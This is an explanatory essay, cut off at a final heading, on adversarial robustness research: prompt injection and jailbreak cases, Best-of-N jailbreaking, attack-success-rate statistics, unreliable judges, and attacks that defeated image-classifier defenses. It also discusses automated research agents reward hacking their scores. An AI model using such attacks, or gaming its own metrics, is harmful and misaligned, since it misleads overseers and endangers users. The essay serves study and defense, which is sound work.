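# Adversarial robustness research as a test of whether safety work can be automated

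## What is adversarial robustness research, and why ask whether AI can automate it?

Adversarial robustness research studies how AI systems behave on inputs that an opponent has designed to make them fail, and how to make them behave correctly anyway. Attack research finds such inputs, and defense research changes the model, or the software around it, so that the inputs no longer cause failures. Spam filters were an early target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks on spam classifiers to 2004 and an effective method against neural networks to 2013. Since then, the targets have expanded from image classifiers to chatbots and then to agents that read a user's email and browse the web.

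AI agents can now run simple research projects on their own if a computer can score the results. Robustness research can be scored this way, unlike much other AI safety work, so it is an obvious place to test whether AI can automate safety research. Its scores are unusual, though, because they depend on an opponent who can change strategy.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

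An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and shifted its pixel values by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

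The direction of each shift is what does the damage. For every pixel value, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise the classifier's error, and then moved the value that way by a fixed amount ε. In symbols, the change they added to the image x was

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where J is the error that training tries to reduce, θ stands for the model's weights and y is the correct label. One such change has almost no effect. But an image has many thousands of pixel values, and all the changes push the output in the same direction. In a simple linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the size of the input even when ε stays tiny. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

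This is also why ordinary testing misses the problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker needs only one failure and can search for it directly instead of sampling at random.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it, or its operator configured it, to refuse. For example, a school might set up a tutoring chatbot to offer hints but never finished answers, and a pupil might find a way of asking that gets the finished answer. That jailbreak is harmless, but developers worry about the same thing happening with dangerous help. Newer models refuse plainly harmful requests more reliably than older ones, but Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026),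 who surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defenses, warn against treating this as robustness, because carefully constructed inputs still get through.

In prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides text in material that the model will read, and the model follows that text instead of its user's instructions. Search Engine Journal describes a mild case from July 2025, when Nikkei Asia found preprints from researchers at 14 institutions with hidden text asking AI reviewers for praise. Responses vary a good deal between products. For its informal June 2026 test, *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, Search Engine World hid text in a page about a pair of earbuds and asked twelve consumer assistants about the product. One obeyed the text and three warned the user.

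Attackers have adjusted as models improved. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), a direct instruction placed in a Wikipedia article could once work, but the most effective injections now resemble the social engineering that con artists use on people. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reports that the company expects some prompt injections against AI browsers to persist.

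Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that altering an image of a panda and hiding a note to a reviewer belong to the same subject, though they look different. In both cases, an attacker searches a huge space of possible inputs for one that makes the system fail, and the defender has to account for the whole space.

### Threat models and kinds of test

No system withstands every conceivable attacker, so a claim of robustness has to come with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the panda example, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the classifier, and may change each pixel value by at most ε. More generally, researchers on image classifiers choose a measure of distance D and count an altered image x′ as a valid attack on the original x only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Without some such limit the test would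 be meaningless, because an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to the limit too. An attack that exceeds it may be worth knowing about, but it does not break the defense, because the claim of robustness did not cover it.

Robustness is harder to define precisely for language models, because a user can type anything and there is no agreed distance within which two requests count as the same.

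The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the changes he is allowed to make. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access, which means he can see the weights and compute gradients, the quantities in the formula above that show which small change does the most harm. A customer of a commercial chatbot normally has black-box access and sees only the model's responses. Researchers tend to assume that the attacker knows a lot. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography under which the defender assumes that the enemy knows how the system works and relies only on secrets that are easy to replace, such as a key.

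Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developers can study and fix the failures. A red team may be a few specialists inside a company, a program that generates attacks, or a crowd, as in the online competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants.

One way to test a defense is a static evaluation, in which the tester runs a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. This takes little effort, and anyone can repeat the test with the same list. But the attacks on the list worked against older systems, so a defense can block all of them and still be vulnerable to a similar attack that isn't on the list.

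In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns how a defense works, asks why known attacks fail against it, and designs or tunes a new one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says the attack must come after the defender has completely specified the defense, and if the defender then changes anything, the attacker gets another turn. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without an adaptive attacker to be of very limited use. Later experience has mostly supported this view. Nasr and colleagues alone got past 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

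### The automated research loop

An automated research loop is a cycle in which an AI agent does the following without a human:

1. It proposes a method or a change to an existing one.
2. It implements the proposal in code.
3. It runs a test that returns a score.
4. It revises, keeping or dropping the change in light of the score, and starts again.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a compact example called autoresearch on March 7, 2026, according to VibecodedThis's *Karpathy's Autoresearch*. An agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and checks one number, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not see in training. If the number falls, the agent keeps its edit. Otherwise, it restores the old version. *karpathy/autoresearch*, an explainer on the project, gives a pace of about 12 experiments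 an hour, or about 100 overnight. Human researchers run this loop by hand. The blog post *Meta-Harness* fairly describes the automated version as greedy hill-climbing, since the agent accepts any immediate improvement without considering the wider range of possible programs.

Such a loop depends on a score that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. The speed and cost of each test limit how many ideas the agent can try. At five minutes a test, a hundred proposals take a night, but if each test needed a week of work from a panel of experts, they would take almost two years.

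The harder requirement is a measurement that can be trusted. The agent keeps whatever improves the score, so it will keep an edit that exploits a flaw in the measurement as readily as one that makes the model better, and each of its hundred experiments is another chance to find such a flaw. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. Karpathy's setup offers some protection by putting the evaluation code off limits to the agent. It also helps that the test text stays the same whatever the agent does.

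### The puzzle

Many questions in AI safety have no metric like bits per byte. In *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), OpenAI's researchers wrote that when they thought about safety, they usually had in mind problems such as how to make systems much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intended. No script measures progress on that problem, but the researchers saw adversarial examples as a concrete problem that could be worked on in the short term.

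The number is the attack success rate, the share of attempted targets on which a given attack, within a given budget, produces the forbidden result. The defender wants it low. For an image classifier, a program can compute this rate without human involvement, so robustness research seems to have the number the loop needs.

A language model that needs one bit per byte to encode a text will still need one bit per byte next week, but the same defense that lets through 2% of attacks today may let through 90% by then because someone has invented a better attack. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works. Ideally, defenders would measure the worst result over every input the threat model allows. Computing that is usually intractable, so they run the strongest attack they have and report the result. That result depends on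 the attack as well as the defense, so it is out of date as soon as a better attack appears.

An opponent who studies each new defense should help automation. As an automated agent optimizes a score, the score can drift away from the goal, and the opponent looks for that gap. *Obfuscated Gradients* likens a final adaptive attack to testing a model on data held back from training, the usual way machine learning researchers avoid fooling themselves. A successful attack is also easy to check, at least for images, by seeing whether the altered picture fools the classifier. Defenders can then use what the attacker finds through adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks generated against it as training proceeds. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits, its error rate on attacks of that type fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. On this view,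 an attacker keeps the score tied to the goal, so an automated loop should make sounder progress with an attacker than without one.

The contrary expectation is that the score is unreliable because it depends on the opponent. A low attack success rate can mean a strong defense or a weak attack. An agent working to lower that rate gets as much credit for confusing the attack program used in the test as for removing a weakness. Defenses have earned misleading scores this way without an agent involved. In 2017 OpenAI found that two leading defenses, including adversarial training, owed part of their apparent strength to gradient masking, in which training makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker but leaves many of the inputs that fool the model in place. The defenses had not been designed to do this, and OpenAI concluded that learning algorithms arrive at gradient masking fairly easily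 when left to find a defense. An automated loop that tries hundreds of defenses would presumably arrive at it more often.

It is also hard to supply a strong attacker to test a defense against. Vassilev and colleagues observe that adversarial testing is difficult and slow, so evaluations of new defenses tend to lack rigor. Even counting successful attacks takes care. Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

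Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a good enough opponent can run inside the loop without making it much slower or more expensive. The history that Nasr and colleagues give supports both sides. Simple programs that used little compute broke the defenses of image classifiers far more effectively than any human could. But the automated attacks available against language models in 2025 were slow and needed a lot of compute, and expert humans routinely did better. One standard attack of that kind takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each, or 256,000 queries for one short string of text.

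## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate describes one attack against one defense. To compute it, a tester must first fix the list of targets, the budget that the attacker may spend on each target, and the judge, which is the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. With those fixed, the rate for attack a on defense d over n targets is

ASR(a, d) = (1/n) · Σᵢ P(the judge records a success on target i within the budget).

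A target is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular forbidden request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because the rate is the share of targets achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests and succeeds once on each of 40 of them. The ASR is 40%, although only 40 of the 5,000 attempts worked.

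### The measured score is a lower bound

Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. The true weakness of a defense is the success rate of the best of them:

W(d) = sup ASR(a, d), over all a in A.

The supremum, written "sup", is the smallest number that no attack in A exceeds. (An infinite set of attacks may have no single best member, so a plain maximum might not exist.) Testers can report only the best result among the k attacks they have tried:

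M(d) = max{ASR(a₁, d), …, ASR(aₖ, d)}.

Each of those k attacks belongs to A, so none can do better than W(d), and therefore M(d) ≤ W(d). Because the measured score M(d) is a maximum, trying more attacks on an unchanged defense can raise it but can't lower it.

A high ASR is therefore good evidence that a defense is weak, but a low ASR is only weak evidence that it is strong. Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses against which a benchmark's ready-made attacks had an ASR as low as 1%, while an adaptive attack had an ASR above 95%. The 1% was a correct but very loose lower bound on the ASR of the best possible attack.

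Measured attack success rates can also rank two defenses in the wrong order. A defense with a measured rate of 5% may have a true rate of 90%, while another with a measured rate of 20% may have a true rate of 25%. This can happen when the second defense's testers searched harder for attacks.

The argument assumes that the judge never records a failure as a success and that the tester has run enough trials for chance not to matter. The first assumption is often false.

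### Repeated attempts

If each independent attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose two models are each tested on 1,000 forbidden requests. The first complies with any request with probability 1% on each attempt. The second always complies with the same ten requests and never with the other 990. Trying each request once gives an attack success rate of about 1% for both models. After 100 attempts per request, the first model's rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the second's is still 1%.

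The two models' order reverses under the stricter rule in *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts a target as broken only if all k attempts succeed. The rate then falls as k grows, and after 100 attempts it is practically zero for the first model and 1% for the second. The usual rule suits an attacker who needs one success and can recognize it, while the stricter rule suits one who needs a reliable attack.

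*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how ASR grows with the number of attempts on real models. The attack needs only black-box access. It repeats a request with random variations until one attempt succeeds or it reaches N attempts. The paper tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of them when asked once, without variation. The attack raised this to 41% with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o it reached 50% with 100 attempts, at a cost of $9, and 89% with 10,000. Some of this growth came from the variation. At 500 attempts, varied requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as plain repetition, depending on the model. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but researchers have remained interested in how ASR grows with attempts.

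Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, −log(ASR) ≈ aN⁻ᵇ, to the curve of attack success rate (ASR) against number of attempts (N). When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is roughly the share of requests for which every attempt has failed, so the law implies that a tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by about the same factor each time.

This is surprisingly slow, because the chance that a single request fails k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the data and found that individual requests did follow this exponential. The overall curve was slower because a small number of requests had a very low p and kept failing long after the others had succeeded. They proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of requests near p = 0 behaves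 like pᵇ⁻¹, and, under mild conditions, only then. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an ASR that rose faster than a power law. This fits the explanation, because every request succeeded against it within the budget, so there were no requests with a very low p to slow the curve.

Researchers still disagree about the exact shape of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a power law in one regime and exponential growth in another. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law and argues that the reported switch to exponential growth results from small datasets. That explanation is plausible, because any finite dataset has a hardest target, and once only that target is left, the curve depends on it alone.

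Testers can estimate the ASR at thousands of attempts without making that many. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts per target, fitted a Beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) to the success probabilities, and predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The naive method, which takes each target's observed rate at face value, was off by 12.04 points, largely because it assumes that a target with no successes in 100 attempts will never have one.

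The number of attempts allowed can decide which attack looks better. A model trained to generate attacks beat simple random variation on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini. By the fifteenth attempt, random variation was ahead, and at 1,000 attempts its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but an adaptive attacker changes its approach after each failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates the effect of repetition from that of adaptation. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model does an office task, such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to support tickets, while another model controls part of the input and tries to make the first model break a rule. The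 attacker sees the defender's earlier responses, while the defender remembers nothing between rounds. A program checks the output for a violation, and each battle ends at the attacker's first success or after 15 rounds.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for 945 battles in all. Jain and colleagues then scored the same transcripts at earlier cutoffs, so only the number of rounds varied.

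| Rounds allowed | ASR on Opus 4.6 | ASR on GPT-5.4 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have passed all three models as nearly perfect. The rates were still rising at round 15, where the experiment stopped to save computation. (In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Jain and colleagues give the 15-round range as 8.3–19.0%. Both versions report 945 battles, so the difference presumably comes from a change in the scoring rules.)

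On three of the scenarios, they also ran an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts or the defender's replies. With the same 15 attempts, it won 0 of 36 battles, while the attacker with a memory won 13. The sample is small, and zero wins in 36 is compatible with a true rate as high as 9.6%, but the gap is too large to be luck. Most of the growth in these scenarios therefore came from learning across attempts, and a tester who extrapolated from independent attempts would have missed that growth.

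Successful attacks were also quite specific to the model they had worked on. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful input sequences word for word. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the same model and in 12% of trials on the other two. This specificity is one reason static evaluations miss weaknesses.

Their results also show that the lower bound can rise as attackers are added. Opus, the attacker that broke the most scenarios, got a violation from Gemini in 9 of the 21. Adding the other two attackers brought the total to 12. Against GPT-5.4 the total rose from 8 to 9, and against Opus itself it stayed at 7. Jain and colleagues report a larger gain, with 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs, but they count every differently worded input separately, and three attackers with three times the budget will almost inevitably produce more of those.

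An ASR averaged over scenarios can also hide large differences between them. In a larger follow-up, Opus leaked a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3 of 60. When the attacker forged a reviewer's authority, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 battles and against Opus in none. Which model has the lower average ASR depends on how many scenarios of each kind the benchmark contains.

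### When the judge is wrong

Deciding whether a language model's response gives harmful help takes judgment, whereas an image classifier's output can be checked against a known label. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers usually have another language model judge the responses.

Suppose the judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures. If the real success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected score is

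TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a real attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, which gives 60%. The second system looks considerably less safe, although only the judge's mix of mistakes differs. A paper therefore needs to report more than its judge's overall accuracy.

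Repeated attempts make a false alarm much more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, and its errors are independent, then 1,000 attempts on a target that never produces a harmful response have a 63% chance of yielding at least one recorded success. The measured score M(d) can then exceed W(d), so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on W(d).

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how often automated judges are wrong about whether a response is harmful. The researchers ran five common attacks on four open-weight models and collected human ratings of 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The human raters agreed with the judge on 1,437, a little over a fifth. The researchers then gave four other widely used judges a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average the judges did only slightly better than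 chance. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

The near-chance result comes from a sample in which every response had already been flagged once, so the harmless ones had all fooled a judge before. The four judges would have done better on a normal mix with many plain refusals. The study also has no human ratings of responses that the first judge passed as safe, so it can't be used to estimate how many real successes that judge missed. But an attack with thousands of attempts collects false alarms, so the finding matters most where ASRs are highest. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues had guarded against this in the original experiments by reviewing every flagged response by hand, which is sound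 practice but means the evaluation still needs a person.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested several optimized attacks, including one trained directly on a judge's verdicts, and found no consistent increase in human-rated harmfulness as the attacks optimized. The judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so this is only weak evidence that the attacks were exploiting the judge's errors. It does suggest that an automated researcher could spend a long time optimizing against such a signal and learn very little.

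Simpler judges also make mistakes. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports that searching responses for stock refusal phrases gives a higher ASR than using a language-model judge. The programmed checks in *Adaptive Adversaries* sometimes undercounted successes instead. One filter was meant to ignore secrets mentioned in a refusal, but it mistook part of a protected email address for a sign of refusal and missed real leaks. A broader check raised the number of successes from 108 to 152 of the 945 battles. Some of the additional successes were responses that only repeated text the attacker had supplied, which breaks the rule as written but reveals nothing.

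### Comparing rates from different papers

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless, across papers and even within a single one. In one example they give, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for a well-known rival. Their attack got 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the rival got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. The two rates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is better.

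This made Chouldechova and colleagues suspicious of elaborate attacks in general. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat unaltered requests up to 50 times each, with control over its sampling settings, and reached a success rate of 83%. An earlier evaluation of 17 attack methods had reported 88% for the best method on the same model, and less than 60% for most of the others they looked at. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a new attack clearly ought to beat plain repetition.

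A poorly chosen list of requests can also inflate the ASR. That earlier evaluation used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, and models complied with between 31% and 52% of them when asked once, without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous. Of the ten on political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Answering the two acceptable requests still raises a model's ASR.

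An automated research loop can avoid part of this trouble by running every attack and defense itself, with the same list, budget and judge. It can't safely take its baselines from published tables. Someone still has to check the judge separately for each model and each attack, because a new defense may change the style of a model's responses enough to change the judge's error rate.

### Harmless requests and useless answers

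A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR is informative only alongside the share of harmless requests that the defense refuses. Even a small share can matter. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a defense refuses 1% of the harmless ones, it refuses about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one it receives.

Jain and colleagues tested this trade-off in an open competition in which teams wrote defensive software around the same small model. Robustness and helpfulness were almost unrelated across teams (a correlation of 0.09), and the median team gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of harmless requests on the first attempt. One team had an ASR of 8.5% and answered 97.8% of the harmless requests, while the organizers' baseline had an ASR of 29.6% and answered 97.1%. Another team answered only 70.8% and still had an ASR of 18.3%.

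So a defense can improve security without losing much usefulness, at least at this level. But the test used ordinary requests, and a cautious model is more likely to wrongly refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks. A language model judged the answers, and the records don't establish that each team submitted the same version of its software to both tests. An agent that optimized only attack success rate would have no reason to prefer the defense that answers 97.8% of harmless requests to one that answers half of them.

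Successful attacks also vary in how useful the response is to the attacker. Hughes and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete, reasoning that fragments can be misused later, though they say most of their successes were comprehensive. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count. The paper cites earlier work that found a large share of supposed jailbreaks gave invented or practically useless answers. Counting such answers is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether the model will refuse, but it overstates the real danger, especially the danger from attackers who lack the expertise to tell a correct answer from an invented one.

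## Why did defenses for image classifiers keep breaking?

Researchers overestimated their defenses for image classifiers for years, even though they didn't depend on an unreliable judge to evaluate them. Between 2016 and 2020, small teams of attackers, each including Nicholas Carlini, broke about thirty published defenses, most of which had looked strong in their developers' own tests.

Those developers usually reported robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them within the allowed limit. A better attack therefore gives a lower number. The most common test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs of ten kinds of object. Its limit was ε = 0.031 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

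### Projected gradient descent

The panda attack computes the gradient once and takes one large step. But the gradient is accurate only close to the point where the attacker computed it, so many small steps usually do more damage. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this kind, works as follows:

1. The attacker starts from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. He computes the gradient of the classifier's error at that point.
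3. He moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the error.
4. If a pixel value is now more than ε from its original, he moves it back to the edge of the allowed range.
5. He repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and may then start again from another random point.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

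xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))),

where Π is the correction in step 4 and the other symbols mean what they did in the panda example. The number of steps matters a good deal. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20.

Gradient masking accounts for a large share of the failures. PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the model's loss. If a defense makes that gradient close to zero, erratic or random, PGD can fail even though adversarial examples are still as close to the original image as before.

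### Defensive distillation

After Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013, the first defenses failed or helped only slightly. Defensive distillation looked far better. Its developers, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

A classifier's last layer gives each label a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Defensive distillation adds a constant T, the temperature:

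probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the raw score of label i. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and uses its probabilities as the training labels for a second network of the same shape. After training the second network at the same temperature, he sets T back to 1 and puts it to use. The softer labels were supposed to prevent overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

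The method mostly just made the raw scores much larger. Training divided every score by 100, so the second network learned to produce scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured an average total score size of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Once T is back at 1, scores this large put the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it never moves from its starting point.

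An attacker who understands this can divide the scores by T again before computing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner did this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), along with two other small changes to a standard attack. The classifier then gave the wrong label they had chosen on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. The three new attacks in their longer paper succeeded on every image.

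That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense also held against a second attack, the one-step method from the panda example. This looked like independent confirmation, but it was weak evidence, because that attack also needs a gradient and also found zero. (Oddly, the one-step attack kept failing even with the scores divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.)

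### Ten ways to detect an attack

Since nobody could get classifiers to label adversarial examples correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such methods from seven papers. They began with an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, which any detector ought to handle. Even then, six of the ten did much worse than their developers had believed. One had caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

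"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors against attacks that took the detector into account. For several detectors, the attack treated "adversarial" as one more label the classifier could give, and searched for an altered image that got the attacker's chosen label instead. All ten detectors failed. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

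A detector can appear to work because of a quirk in the test data. One detector looked for adversarial images using principal components, the main patterns of variation in a set of images. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial images had unusual amounts of the least important components. This was because MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black square, so the pixels at the border are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had slightly brightened them. The detector found no difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, and an attacker on MNIST could evade it by changing only the more important components.

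Combining several weak defenses didn't help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that attacks designed for such combinations defeated them with only small changes to the image, and that the combinations were not significantly more resilient than the individual defenses.

### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defense. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits set in each paper. Because the researchers examined every eligible paper, they can't have picked out the weak ones.

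Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most tiny changes to the pixel leave the row unchanged, but some flip a digit. The encoding's graph is a staircase, with a gradient of zero on the flat parts and no gradient at the jumps.

Athalye and colleagues got around this by using two versions of the encoding. They ran the image forward through the real staircase to get the classifier's actual output. When they worked backward through the network to compute the gradient, they replaced the staircase with a ramp of roughly the same shape. Each gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still makes progress. The method is especially simple when a defense g merely cleans up the image before the classifier f sees it. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can treat the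 derivative of g as 1 and use

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Other defenses behave randomly. One enlarges each image by a random amount and pads it at random before classifying it, so a change that works on one try may fail on the next. Here the attacker averages the gradient over many random transformations t₁, …, tₙ:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

This defense kept an accuracy of 32.8% when its developers tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of random choices. They dismissed an attack on a larger range of choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used averaging to carry out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

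They also listed warning signs of a masked gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.

Each of these signs should be impossible if the gradient attack is working properly. Thermometer encoding's developers had published one of them themselves. Their white-box attack left robust accuracy at 80%, while adversarial images made for a different model reduced it to 67%. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the 80% had to be too high.

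### Why adversarial training survived

The other two of the nine papers used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove the claims of either. The stronger result was that of Mądry and colleagues, who framed training as a contest. They look for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is any change to the image that the threat model allows and E is the average over training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the change that does the most damage to the current model. The outer minimum is the defender's, to choose weights that keep the error low even then. If that worst-case error were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the model.

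Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, they ran seven steps of the attack against the current model, then adjusted its weights to label the altered images correctly. Under Danskin's theorem, an adjustment computed at the inner maximum also lowers the worst-case error. The theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold for these networks, but the error fell steadily in practice.

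Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) depends on PGD coming close to the worst case. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final errors were similar, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that other attacks using gradients were unlikely to find anything much worse. This wasn't a proof, since a rare and much more damaging image could still exist, but they also tried other attacks and published their models with an invitation to break them.

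Adversarial training works much less well with a weak attack than with a strong one. When the allowed perturbation (ε) was larger, models trained on a one-step attack learned to recognize the narrow set of images it produces and had no robustness to PGD, a multi-step attack. Developers at the time often trained on one-step attacks, which may be why OpenAI found gradient masking in adversarial training in 2017.

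The defense from Mądry and colleagues lasted because it left the gradient usable and they had already tested it against a strong attack. When Athalye and colleagues attacked it, they measured a robust accuracy of 47%, about the same as the 45.8% in the original paper. Mądry and colleagues had called their own result "still far from satisfactory", since more than half of the altered images still fooled the classifier. The defense also lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%, from 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training, and smaller networks trained this way sometimes gave every image the same label. The protection did not extend far beyond the kind of change used in training.

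### Thirteen defenses with better tests

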